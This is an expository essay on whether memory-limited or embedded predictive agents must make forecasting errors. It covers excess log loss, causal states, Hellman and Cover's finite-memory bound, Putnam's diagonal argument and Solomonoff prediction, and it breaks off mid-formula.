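# Must a limited agent mispredict a world larger than itself?

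## What it means for a limited agent to mispredict

A predictive agent is anything that uses its past observations to form expectations and acts on them, such as an animal looking for food, a person planning a journey or a program trading shares. All such agents are limited, because they remember only part of what they have observed and have to act before they have calculated everything that would help. They are also part of the world they predict. Researchers in machine learning, economics, biology and philosophy have asked whether a limited agent must make mistakes, whether those mistakes follow a pattern, and how the agent can limit the harm they cause. In machine learning, this work starts from the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is bigger than the agent.

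### From a perfect predictor to small worlds

Laplace (1902) described an unlimited predictor in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a work that grew out of a 1795 lecture. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For it, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace thought astronomy gives people a faint idea of such an intelligence, but that they will always remain infinitely far from it. On this view, people attribute events to chance when they do not know the causes. A molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's orbit, and the two look different only because people know less about the molecule.

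Economists long modeled a person as an "economic man" who knows his options, computes where each one leads and picks the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed to replace him with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have, an approach that economists now call bounded rationality. Simon treated limits on computation as fixed conditions of a decision, like an animal's top running speed. Part of what we call the environment, he wrote, may therefore lie "within the skin" of the organism. He also let the chooser sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of ranking them all, which saves a great deal of work in chess. From two middle-game positions, he roughly estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10^24 legal variations, and that a player who searches only for a clearly won position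 can get by with examining fewer than a hundred. Simon admitted that he was drawing on common experience here more than on data.

The statistician Leonard Savage had met the same difficulty a year earlier, coming from probability theory. His theory describes a person who assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and chooses the act with the best expected result. Taken literally, it requires the person to choose a policy for their whole life in advance, with every possible state in view. Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that many economists apply the theory everywhere, although Savage called doing so "utterly ridiculous" and confined it to small worlds. A person forms a small world by ignoring some of the distinctions in the grand world. For example, a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about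 the one brown egg in the box needs just two, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the dozen. Grouping states this way does no harm as long as the ignored differences don't affect the decision, but Savage could give no general rule for choosing the groups.

### An agent and its two limits

A limited agent bundles its own past in much the same way. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, make this precise for continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems which go on learning as data arrive. At each step the agent receives an observation $X_t$ and combines it with its previous agent state $U_{t-1}$ to form a new one:

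$$U_t = \pi(U_{t-1}, X_t)$$

The agent state is everything the agent retains of its past. The agent uses it to form a forecast, which is a probability for each thing it might observe next. Most agents also use the forecast to choose an action. The next observation then arrives, and the process repeats. Any two histories that lead to the same agent state therefore lead to the same forecast.

In an imaginary town, each day is either wet or dry and has an 80% chance of matching the day before. A gadget that stores only whether today was wet has two possible agent states, and it needs no more than that to forecast the town's weather. A gadget without memory has only one state, so it has to give the same forecast every day.

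Capacity is the limit on how much the agent state can hold about the past. One can measure it by counting the states the agent can be in, or in bits, where *n* bits distinguish 2^n states. Kumar and colleagues use a more general measure, the mutual information between the history and the agent state, which is how much someone would learn about the history by looking at the state. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The World Is Bigger!* that mutual information is difficult to measure or enforce outside examples simple enough to solve on paper. This measure also covers only storage, so an agent with a rich memory but no time to work out what follows from it would count as a high-capacity agent.

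Whether a given capacity is small depends on the world. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies a decision maker whose memory may grow with the number of possible states. If memory per state does not grow, the world counts as big, and under the paper's assumptions the best achievable performance eventually gets worse, even though total memory keeps growing.

An embedded agent faces a different limit because it is part of the environment it predicts and acts on. Its memory takes up part of the world, and its actions change what it will observe next. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent and the model itself, which leads to puzzles of self-reference.

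An agent can have either limit without the other. A weather program on an old laptop has little capacity, but if nobody reads its output, it is effectively separate from the weather it forecasts. A bank with a hall full of computers may have more than enough capacity to forecast one share price and still move that price whenever it trades on the forecast. AIXI, an idealised agent with no capacity limit, considers every computable environment and could not run on any real computer. In its original version, it is separate from its world. Lewandowski and colleagues note that Orseau and Ring later gave it an embedded formulation but did not address learning under limited capacity.

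Any agent that could actually exist, though, tends to be short of capacity because it is inside its world. Lewandowski and colleagues study a class of worlds that includes Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is fixed and deterministic. An agent in such a world is a pattern on a finite patch of the grid. To work out one cell's colour one step ahead, it generally needs the colours of nine cells. It needs 25 for two steps and 441 for ten, so an agent with a patch of any fixed size runs out of room if it tries to predict far enough ahead. An experimenter can raise a cap on a program's memory, but enlarging the agent's patch doesn't remove this limit, because the larger patch is still a finite part of the same infinite grid.

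### Measuring a misprediction

If the gadget gives rain a probability of 80% and the day stays dry, it is hard to call the forecast wrong, because one such day in five should be dry. Log loss deals with this by scoring a forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base two. The 80% forecast has a loss of 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. If the chance of rain really is 80%, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits, and any other forecast would have a higher average loss.

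Now take the gadget without memory. Over the long run half the days in this town are wet, so the best it can do is to give 50% every day, which costs exactly 1 bit whatever happens. The difference of 0.28 bits a day is its excess error: the part of the expected loss that a forecaster with the whole history and unlimited computation would not have had. Kumar and colleagues write this down for any agent as a long-run average,

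$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \limsup_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_{KL}\big(P(X_{t+1}\mid H_t)\,\|\,P(X_{t+1}\mid U_t)\big)\right]$$

where $H_t$ is the full history and $d_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss that comes from using the second set of probabilities when the first is correct. The formula is generous in one respect. It credits the agent with the best forecast that anyone could extract from its state, and a real agent may well extract less.

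An error is systematic if it recurs in the same kind of situation, so that an outside observer could predict it. The memoryless gadget makes systematic errors, because its probability of rain is thirty points too low after every wet day and thirty points too high after every dry day. Over a year, its forecasts would look faultless, since the gadget gave 50% each time and it rained on about half the days. An observer can see the error only by sorting the days by the previous day's weather, which the gadget has no record of.

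### Five sources of error

Forecasts fail for different reasons, and everyday life has cases of each:

- Chance in the world: a fair coin lands tails after someone has bet on heads.
- Too little data so far: a newcomer to a town misjudges how long the bus takes on the first morning.
- Too little capacity: a waiter without a notepad takes twelve orders and brings someone the wrong soup.
- A true hypothesis that the agent never considers: a driver checks the battery and the fuel, and it never occurs to him that a marten has chewed through a cable.
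- A world that changes or reacts to the forecast: a bridge closes on a commuter's usual route, or a traffic app reports a clear road and thereby fills it with cars.

Errors due to chance don't come from the agent's limits, unless Laplace was right that every chance event has a hidden cause. Even then, the cause may have left no trace in anything the agent could have observed, in which case a forecaster with the full history would predict no better. In the town example, chance accounts for the 0.72 bits of loss that every forecaster incurs.

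A shortage of data also affects every agent, but the effect fades as more data arrives. Laplace gives an example with three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows only this assigns a probability of one third to drawing black from urn C. Learning that urn A is white raises the probability to one half, and learning that B is also white raises it to one. If C is the black urn, the forecast's log loss falls from 1.58 bits to 1 and then to 0, with no change in the forecaster's memory or intelligence.

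Errors from too little capacity follow, by definition, from being limited. Kumar and colleagues prove that the excess error of an agent in their framework splits exactly into two parts. One is forgetting, where the agent drops something from its state that would have helped with later forecasts, and the other is implasticity, where it fails to take in something useful from a new observation. The waiter forgets if hearing the ninth order makes him lose the second, and shows implasticity if he never takes in the ninth. More experience may not help him, and for some worlds mathematicians have proved that an agent with a fixed memory can never get its error below a certain level above zero.

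Errors that come from never considering the true hypothesis are harder to attribute to an agent's limits. Binmore argues that a person with finite computing power explores the likely possibilities in depth and hardly looks at the marginal ones, and that nobody would blame Newton for not asking whether velocities still add up near the speed of light. This seems true of people. But an agent with unlimited memory would make the same error if its list of hypotheses omitted the truth, and a small agent may do very well if its short list happens to include it. So limits make this kind of error likely but aren't necessary for it.

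Kumar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change that look alike to the agent. In Permuted MNIST, a standard test for continual learning, a program classifies images of handwritten digits whose pixels are scrambled in a new way at intervals. Earlier scrambles don't reveal the next one, so even an agent with perfect memory has to learn afresh. Other worlds seem to change only because the agent forgets. A shopkeeper who remembers only three months of sales sees a shift in demand every December, while ten years of ledgers would show her the same rise each winter. More capacity would fix her error. It wouldn't fix the traffic app's error, which comes from embedding, because the app's forecast alters the traffic however much memory it has.

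### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Limited agents mispredict" can mean that an agent sometimes errs, that its error rate never falls to zero, that it errs in the same situations each time, or that its errors harm it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a theorem about memory can prove that some rate of error is permanent without showing that the errors do harm. A count of dead animals by a roadside shows harm, but may not show whether a limitation of the animals caused it. The proofs, measurements and observations that follow therefore need sorting by the claim they support.

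We can learn almost nothing about an agent's limits from the fact that it sometimes errs. The gadget with one bit of memory forecasts as well as any forecaster in its town can, but the weather it rated less likely still occurs one day in five.

An error rate that never falls to zero is more interesting, if we count only excess error. The memoryless gadget's excess error stays at 0.28 bits a day however long it runs. But such a claim always concerns a given capacity, and here a single bit of memory would eliminate this error. Kumar and colleagues describe richer worlds in which no finite amount of memory can eliminate it. In the simplest of these, ten times the capacity cuts the smallest possible error to roughly a tenth.

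Errors can continue at a permanent rate without being systematic. A shop assistant who can remember only ten of her hundred regular customers, with the ten changing at random, will make mistakes for as long as she works there, but nobody could predict which customer she will get wrong. Errors can also be systematic but temporary, as when a British visitor to France looks the wrong way at every kerb for the first fortnight. Still, there is some reason to expect systematic errors when memory is limited. *Learning in a Small/Big World* proves that in a big world, under any way of updating a limited memory, the decision maker chooses almost all actions only negligibly often in the long run, whatever the true state is. In effect, the decision maker ignores almost all states, and an observer who knew which ones could predict where the decision maker will fail.

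Harm depends on what the agent does with its forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 40% will carry it every day if they rely on the memoryless gadget, but with the better gadget would leave it at home after dry days. Someone who takes it at 10% carries it every day with either gadget, so the worse forecasts do them no harm. Simon's house seller, who regards anything above $15,000 as satisfactory, will accept the next offer whether it is $16,000 or $25,000, even if he badly mispredicted it. He would have liked the larger sum, as Simon concedes, but a fixed threshold may be a sensible rule if offers arrive one at a time and he must answer each before the next. A small excess error can also do serious harm. A household that puts the yearly chance of a flood at 0.1% when it is really 1% may drown because of that mistake, even though its excess error is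 about 0.02 bits a year, a small fraction of what the memoryless gadget loses in a day.

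## How limited memory sets a floor on prediction error

In the imaginary town, the gadget without memory loses 0.28 bits a day more than it would if it knew the whole weather record. This equals the amount of information about tomorrow that the record contains and the gadget lacks. The same equality holds for every agent, so we can use it to ask how well the best possible agent of a given size could do.

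### The information an agent lacks

Take a forecaster who knows the full history $H_t$ and gives the correct probabilities. Its average log loss is the uncertainty that remains about the next observation for someone who knows the history. Information theorists call this conditional entropy and write it $\mathbb{H}(X_{t+1}\mid H_t)$. The best forecast anyone could make from the agent state $U_t$ alone has an average loss of $\mathbb{H}(X_{t+1}\mid U_t)$, so the excess error at that step is

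$$\mathbb{H}(X_{t+1}\mid U_t)-\mathbb{H}(X_{t+1}\mid H_t)$$

The agent formed its state from the history. Someone who already has the history therefore learns nothing more about the next observation by looking at the state, and adding $U_t$ to the second term doesn't change its value:

$$\mathbb{H}(X_{t+1}\mid U_t)-\mathbb{H}(X_{t+1}\mid U_t,H_t)=\mathbb{I}(X_{t+1};H_t\mid U_t)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the history adds about the next observation once the agent state is known. Kumar and colleagues use this identity in proving that excess error splits into forgetting and implasticity. An agent has no excess error exactly when its state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the next observation, and discarding the rest adds no error.

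An agent with a capacity of *c* bits can't know more than *c* bits about the next observation, so its excess error is at least the information that the whole history holds about that observation, minus *c*. This lower limit is exact for the memoryless gadget but useless for most agents. If every day is either wet or dry, for example, the history can hold at most one bit about tomorrow, so the limit is zero or less for any agent with a capacity of one bit or more. Such an agent may still be bound to err, because it has to keep its memory up to date as well as use it.

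### A machine with two states

Suppose the world repeats 0, 0, 1 forever, and a machine with two states guesses each symbol before it arrives. The guess depends only on the machine's current state. The machine then reads the symbol and moves to a state that depends on that symbol and its current state.

Two states seem to be enough, because only two labels are needed, "0 next" and "1 next". The right guess is 0 after a 1 and after the first 0, and 1 after the second 0. An operator who could see the whole sequence and set the label at each step would never make a mistake. The labels have an entropy of 0.92 bits, which is less than the one bit that two states can hold.

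Without the operator, the machine errs at least once in every pass through 0, 0, 1. If both of its states give the same guess, it errs because each pass contains both symbols. Otherwise one state, A, guesses 0 and the other, B, guesses 1. To get a whole pass right, the machine must be in A when each 0 arrives and in B when the 1 arrives. So the first 0 has to leave it in A, and the second has to move it from A to B. It can't do both, because its rule gives only one next state for reading a 0 in A. At least a third of its guesses are therefore wrong. A machine that always guesses 0 achieves exactly that rate with no memory.

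Three states are enough to avoid every error. They record whether zero, one or two 0s have appeared since the last 1, and the machine guesses 0, 0 and 1 respectively. Any 1 sends the machine to the first state, so even if it starts in the wrong state, it makes no errors after the first 1.

The two-state machine's errors are systematic. The pattern has three positions and the machine has two states, so together they have only six possible configurations and soon settle into a repeating cycle. An observer who tracks both can predict which guesses will be wrong. For example, a machine that moves to B on every 0 and to A on every 1 wrongly guesses 1 for the second 0 in every pass.

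The same limit appears under log loss, when the machine states probabilities. Suppose it assigns 0 a probability of 100% in state A and 50% in state B. Its loss is then zero on the first 0 and one bit on each of the next two symbols, an average of two thirds of a bit per step. The machine loses that bit in state B because it has no record of whether it has seen one 0 or two, which the full history would show.

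The proof assumes that the machine's rule is deterministic. A random rule can lower the error rate from one in three to one in four, which is the best any two-state machine can do. Under this rule, a 0 in state A moves the machine to B with probability one half, a 0 in state B leaves it there, and a 1 always moves it to A. The machine then gets the first 0 right every time, the second wrong half the time, and the 1 wrong a quarter of the time. The proof also assumes that the guess depends only on the state. If it could also depend on the latest symbol, two states would be enough to predict every symbol correctly, because the symbol would serve as extra memory.

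### Causal states

One can find how many states a world requires by grouping together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the future. Crutchfield and Young introduced these groups, called causal states, in 1989. The world that repeats 0, 0, 1 has three. The town has two, because only today's weather matters for predicting tomorrow's, and a series of fair coin tosses has one, because past tosses don't help predict future ones.

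Shalizi and Crutchfield (*Computational Mechanics*, 1999) proved that the causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, and that no simpler set of states can match them. If another set predicts equally well, each of its states must lie inside a single causal state, except for pasts with probability zero. A state that overlapped two causal states would mix pasts with different futures and lose information. They also proved that the current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state. The labels "0 next" and "1 next" lack this property, because when a 0 follows the label "0 next", the correct new label could be either one.

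Shalizi and Crutchfield note that causal states are optimal for predicting futures of every length, and that someone who cares only about the next few symbols can sometimes merge two of them and store less, as the two labels do. An agent that has to update its own memory can't save states this way if it always gives the right probabilities for the next observation. The probability of any two observations in a row is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The agent's current state gives the first factor and its updated state will give the second, so the current state already fixes the right probabilities for the pair. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences. The agent is therefore right about futures of every length, and needs at least as many states as the world has causal states.

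If a world has more causal states than the agent has states, the agent's excess error can't be zero. When the agent is a deterministic machine and there are only finitely many possible observations, there are only finitely many machines of that size. The lowest excess error among them is therefore above zero, and it is a floor for every agent of that size.

A world's statistical complexity is the average memory, in bits, that its causal states take up. For a pattern that repeats every *p* steps, it is log₂ *p*, or 1.58 bits for 0, 0, 1 and 2.81 bits for a weekly timetable. For the town, it is one bit. Some worlds have infinitely many causal states, even a continuum of them. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems assume that the world's statistics don't change over time and that the forecaster already knows them. The theorems therefore give the memory needed to predict a world once its statistics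 are known, but they give little information about how an agent could learn those statistics.

### Paying for memory

An agent that can't store all the causal states has to choose what to keep. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, Complexity and Learning*, focus on predictive information, the mutual information between the past and the future. They write that any other information about the past is "useless to the organism".

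Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that predictive information is only a lower limit on the memory an agent needs. In the town, the whole past holds 0.28 bits about the whole future, but a gadget has to store today's weather, a full bit, to capture all 0.28. The other 0.72 bits have no predictive value, but the gadget can't separate them from the part that does. In a world that simply repeats a pattern, the predictive information equals the memory needed.

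The information bottleneck, a method from information theory that Susanne Still has applied to prediction, treats the choice as a purchase. It looks for the agent state that minimizes

$$\mathbb{I}(\text{past};U)-\beta\,\mathbb{I}(U;\text{future})$$

where $\beta$ is the number of bits of memory that one bit of foresight is worth. If $\beta$ is very large, the best state is the causal state, by Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems. As $\beta$ falls, it pays to blur the distinctions that matter least. In the town, when one bit of foresight is worth less than about 2.8 bits of memory, it is best to remember nothing.

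Between these extremes, suppose the gadget's memory cell records the wrong weather on 11% of days, at random. The cell then holds only half a bit about the past. After a day recorded as wet, the gadget can give rain a probability of 73% instead of 80%, and its excess error is 0.11 bits a day. The first half bit of capacity reduces the loss by about 0.16 bits a day compared with having no memory, and the second half bit would remove the remaining 0.11.

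The gadget observes the weather afresh each day, so it doesn't need to store anything for longer than a day. The calculation is harder when an agent must carry information forward through many updates. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes the trade-off between the number of memory states and how informative they can be as a variant of the bottleneck problem, and notes that it is generally difficult to work out. Mathematicians have an exact answer for one important case.

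### Which coin is it?

Someone has picked one of two coins at random. One lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. An agent watches repeated tosses of the chosen coin and has to say which one it is. If it could count every toss, it could become as certain as it liked. A perfect forecaster would track the number of heads minus the number of tails, but this difference can be any whole number, so no finite memory can hold it.

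Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run error for an agent with *m* states and a fixed updating rule, for any two hypotheses about a series of independent observations. If the hypotheses are equally probable at the start, their formula reduces to

$$P^*=\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(m-1)/2}}$$

$\gamma$ measures how strong the evidence from single observations can be. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and $\gamma$ is the largest such ratio divided by the smallest. Heads has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and tails has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so here $\gamma$ is 2.25. An agent with two states is wrong at least 40% of the time. The minimum falls to 16% with five states and 4% with nine, but no finite number of states brings it to zero, even after infinitely many tosses.

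The error has a floor because the states of a small memory can't differ much in how strongly they indicate one coin over the other. Each state has a ratio of how often the agent is in it with the 60% coin to how often it is there with the 40% coin. Hellman and Cover proved that this ratio can vary between states by a factor of at most $\gamma^{m-1}$. With five states, the factor is 2.25⁴, or about 25.6. The agent does best to split this into two equal factors of about 5.06, so that one state indicates the 60% coin and another indicates the 40% coin, each with odds of 5.06 to 1 of being right. Each is then wrong one time in 6.06, which is the 16%.

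*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes the machine that Hellman and Cover used to approach the floor. Its states are arranged in a row. Heads moves it one place to the right, tails moves it one place to the left, and its answer is the end it has reached. At either end, a toss in the opposite direction moves it away only with a very small probability. The smaller this probability, the closer the error comes to the floor, although no machine reaches the floor.

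This is a much better use of memory than keeping a record of recent tosses. An agent that stores the last three tosses needs eight states, and going by the majority, it is wrong 35% of the time, while the floor for eight states is below 6%.

Being wrong about the coin adds little log loss. An agent with two states can only remember the last toss, so it gives heads a probability of 52% or 48% on the next one. It loses 0.028 bits per toss more than someone who knows the coin, almost as much as the 0.029 bits that an agent without memory loses. An agent with nine states that performs near the floor loses 0.004 bits. A bet on which coin it is would show the agent's limits far more clearly than its forecasts of single tosses do.

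The theorem still holds if the coin's bias changes between tosses. Managoli and Prabhakaran let an adversary choose the bias before each toss, after seeing all earlier tosses and every state the machine has been in. If the adversary must keep the chance of heads at 60% or more under one hypothesis and 40% or less under the other, their result gives exactly the same floor.

This floor depends on the agent's rule staying the same. Berg and colleagues point out that if the agent can consult a clock and change its rule over time, three states are enough to tell the coins apart with as small an error as one likes. *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) shows that with eight states and a rule that changes over time, an agent can watch a coin and make only finitely many mistakes about whether its bias is a rational number, except for a negligible set of irrational biases.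 These results don't count the clock as part of the agent's memory. But a clock that counts tosses has to store the count, which takes more and more bits as the tosses go on, so Berg and colleagues leave such agents out of their survey. Some agents can read part of the time from their surroundings instead of storing it, as an animal does when it tells the season from the length of the day.

The machine also needs random numbers to decide when to leave an end state. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, showed that for any number of states *m*, there are problems in which every deterministic agent with *m* states does hardly better than guessing, while a randomized agent with two states is almost always right. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, derived a lower bound on the error of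 deterministic machines and found that adding states can reduce their error far more slowly than it reduces the error of randomized ones. The floor therefore depends on both the number of states and whether the agent has a source of randomness outside its memory.

### Why a good memory ignores evidence

It seems wasteful for the machine to ignore most of the contrary evidence once it has reached an end state. For the two coins, one can check this by comparing three rules that differ only in what happens there. All three start in the middle of the row:

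| When a toss contradicts an end state, the machine | Error with 5 states | Error with 9 states |
|---|---|---|
| always moves off | 27% | 14% |
| never moves off | 31% | 16% |
| moves off very rarely | 16% | 4% |

A machine that always leaves the end of the row after a contrary toss spends much of its time in the middle, where its position says little about which coin is being tossed. One that never leaves an end gets stuck with its first conclusion, which may rest on two tosses. One that rarely leaves is nearly always at an end, and it leaves the wrong end much sooner than the right one because contrary tosses are more common at the wrong end.

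Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, argues that such a rule would produce several well-known biases in human judgement. Her decision maker receives signals about which of two things is true and must choose between two actions when the signals stop, which happens with a fixed probability after each one. He has a limited number of memory states and uses them as well as possible. In a 2003 working paper of the same title, Wilson shows that if he expects a long series of signals, he almost stops responding to evidence once he is as convinced as his memory allows. His chance of being right then approaches the highest value that Hellman and Cover's formula permits.

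The order of the evidence therefore matters, although it would not for a forecaster with perfect memory. The decision maker gives too much weight to the earliest signals in a short series, because they determine which end state he reaches first, and to the latest signals in a very long series, because any advantage of the early signals has worn off.

The same evidence can also move two people's beliefs further apart. Suppose each has four memory states in a row, with the first person starting in state 2 and the second in state 3, and both see tails, heads, heads. The first moves to state 1 after the tails and will probably stay there through both heads. The second moves down to state 2 and then up through state 3 to state 4. If the first person does stay in state 1, both end up more certain of the opposite beliefs they leaned toward at the start. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment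 by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and mostly became more convinced of their own side.

If the evidence varies in strength, the best rule responds only to the strongest kind of signal on each side and ignores weaker signals, even though they are also informative. An observer who knows the decision maker's memory state can predict which evidence he will ignore, so the decision maker's errors are systematic. Learning about them wouldn't help him. Wilson proves that a decision maker who knows his own rule, and intends to follow it the rest of the time, gains nothing by departing from it in any one state.

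The model shows that these biases could come from making the best use of a small memory. It doesn't show that they do in people, who may cling to their opinions out of pride or loyalty. An experiment could test this with people who keep a written tally of the evidence. The tally gives them far more than five memory states, so if the theory is right, they should be much less stubborn about whatever they tally.

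### When the floor is zero

None of these floors depends directly on the size of the world. Suppose a city has a million street lamps that all flash together in the pattern off, off, on. There are 2^1,000,000 conceivable arrangements of lit and unlit lamps, but an agent with three states can forecast every lamp without error because the city has only three causal states. If each lamp were instead a fair coin tossed once a second, even the best forecaster would lose a million bits per second. An agent with no memory would still have zero excess error, because past tosses don't help predict future ones. To show that a small agent must mispredict a large world, one has to show that the world has more distinctions that matter for its future than the agent can keep track of.

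A simple rule doesn't guarantee a floor of zero. As Shalizi and Crutchfield note, a short computer program may need more and more storage as it runs. Consider a sequence in which the gaps between 1s grow by one 0 each time: 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on. The pattern is easy to continue, but any deterministic machine with *m* states makes a mistake in every gap of *m* or more 0s. To get such a gap right, it would have to guess 0 each time and then guess 1 at the end. At least one of its states must guess 1, so fewer than *m* of them guess 0, and the machine has to repeat a state within the first *m* 0s. From then on it stays in the same loop, guessing 0 every time, and misses the 1.

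A machine that always guesses 0 makes one mistake per gap in this world. Because the gaps get longer, its error rate falls towards zero, but it never stops making mistakes. A floor of zero on the average error therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine can eventually predict without error.

Whoever built the three-state machine for the street lamps already knew the pattern, an advantage that real agents often lack. For a known pattern of ten symbols, each 0 or 1, an agent needs at most ten states, one for each position. If it knows only that some pattern of ten symbols repeats, it has to remember the last ten symbols to predict the next one, which takes 1,024 states. An agent with a hundred states can therefore predict the world perfectly in the first case but is bound to make errors in the second, even though the world is equally regular in both.

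## Sequences that defeat any given predictor, and what a forecaster can still guarantee

An agent with unlimited memory could keep its whole history, so none of these floors would apply to it. But if the agent is a computer program, there is always a sequence with a definite rule on which it errs every time, even if it also has unlimited time to calculate.

### Doing the opposite

In *'Degree of Confirmation' and Inductive Logic*, Putnam (1963) used this fact against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two conditions. A good method of prediction should eventually learn to predict every computable sequence, meaning one that some program could print symbol by symbol forever. The method should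 also be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

No method meets both conditions. Putnam's own proof is somewhat involved, but a simpler version works for any program that reads the symbols so far and guesses whether the next one will be 0 or 1:

1. Run the predictor before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Show it the symbols written so far, run it again, and write down the opposite of its new guess.
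3. Repeat step 2 forever.

A program can run the predictor and print the opposite of each guess, which produces a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every symbol. Giving the predictor more memory or computing time wouldn't help, since the proof sets no limit on either. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence.

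The resulting sequence can be very simple. In the imaginary town, weather that alternates between wet and dry days defeats the rule "tomorrow will be like today". The rule "tomorrow will differ from today" predicts that weather perfectly, but it is wrong every day in a town where it never stops raining.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument. They keep a list of proposed hypotheses and use the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will end up using it. Sterkenburg replies that this only describes a type of method, because a particular method also needs a way of coming up with hypotheses. If a program does that too, the whole method is a computable predictor, and some sequence defeats it.

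### The same argument for probabilities

Stating probabilities instead of guesses doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or less, and stays dry otherwise. The forecaster then loses at least one bit every day, while someone who knew the rule would lose nothing. The town gadget with one bit of memory gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, so under this rule the weather alternates between wet and dry, and the gadget loses 2.32 bits a day.

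Such a forecaster is also miscalibrated. When a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Here it rains on every day with a forecast of 50% or less and on no other day.

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible history of the weather and updates by the laws of probability. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, pointed out that whatever probabilities the forecaster starts with, this certainty is misplaced for some weather. He let the true chance of rain depend on the forecast so that the two always differ. If the true chance is 80% whenever the forecast is 30%, for example, it will rain on about 80% of the days with a 30%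 forecast. In a comment on Oakes's paper in the same issue, Dawid concluded that "there is no universal algorithm" for learning from experience.

### A powerful predictor must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measured a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program can print a sequence that defeats a given predictor by running the predictor and flipping each guess. This program consists of the predictor and a short instruction, so a predictor 1,000 bits long fails on some sequence whose complexity is at most 1,000 bits plus a small constant.

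Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many errors on it. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It can't learn the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction, so that sequence has a complexity of more than *n* bits. But the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must be at least *n* bits long, up to that constant.

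A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits doesn't need to be much longer than *n* bits itself. Legg describes one with a built-in count of the programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then predicts with the first program whose output matches the observations. Once it has seen enough of a sequence to tell the programs that print forever apart, it makes no more errors on that sequence. The built-in count takes about *n* bits to write down, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's length.

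These results limit an agent differently from the floors in the previous section. Legg gives his predictors unlimited storage, so they can remember the entire past. They mispredict because of what their programs contain before the first observation.

A short program can still learn some extremely complex sequences. If a sequence is a million random bits followed by 0s forever, a program that always guesses 0 makes about half a million errors and then none. It also learns every other sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. But no short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

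Legg also proved that mathematicians can't identify powerful predictors beyond a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits. For any complexity above that level, some predictors can learn every sequence up to it, but no one can prove within a given consistent system of axioms that a particular predictor is one of them.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does learn every computable sequence. It gives every possible program a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. After each symbol arrives, it discards the programs that would have printed something else and forecasts the next symbol according to the weights of those that remain.

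Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol with more weight behind it. Each error then eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong symbol, which held at least half of the remaining weight. If a 100-bit program prints the true sequence, it starts with a weight of 2^−100 and keeps it. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after 100 errors it is at most 2^−100. A 101st error would bring the total below that program's weight, which is impossible, so the predictor makes at most 100 errors.

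Every machine with finitely many states makes mistakes forever when predicting the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on, where each run of zeros is one longer than the last. A short program prints this sequence, so Solomonoff's predictor makes only a few errors before it gets every symbol right.

If the world involves chance, even an informed forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes errors. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compared the two when both guess at random in proportion to their probabilities. He proved that Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than

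$$H+\sqrt{2EH}$$

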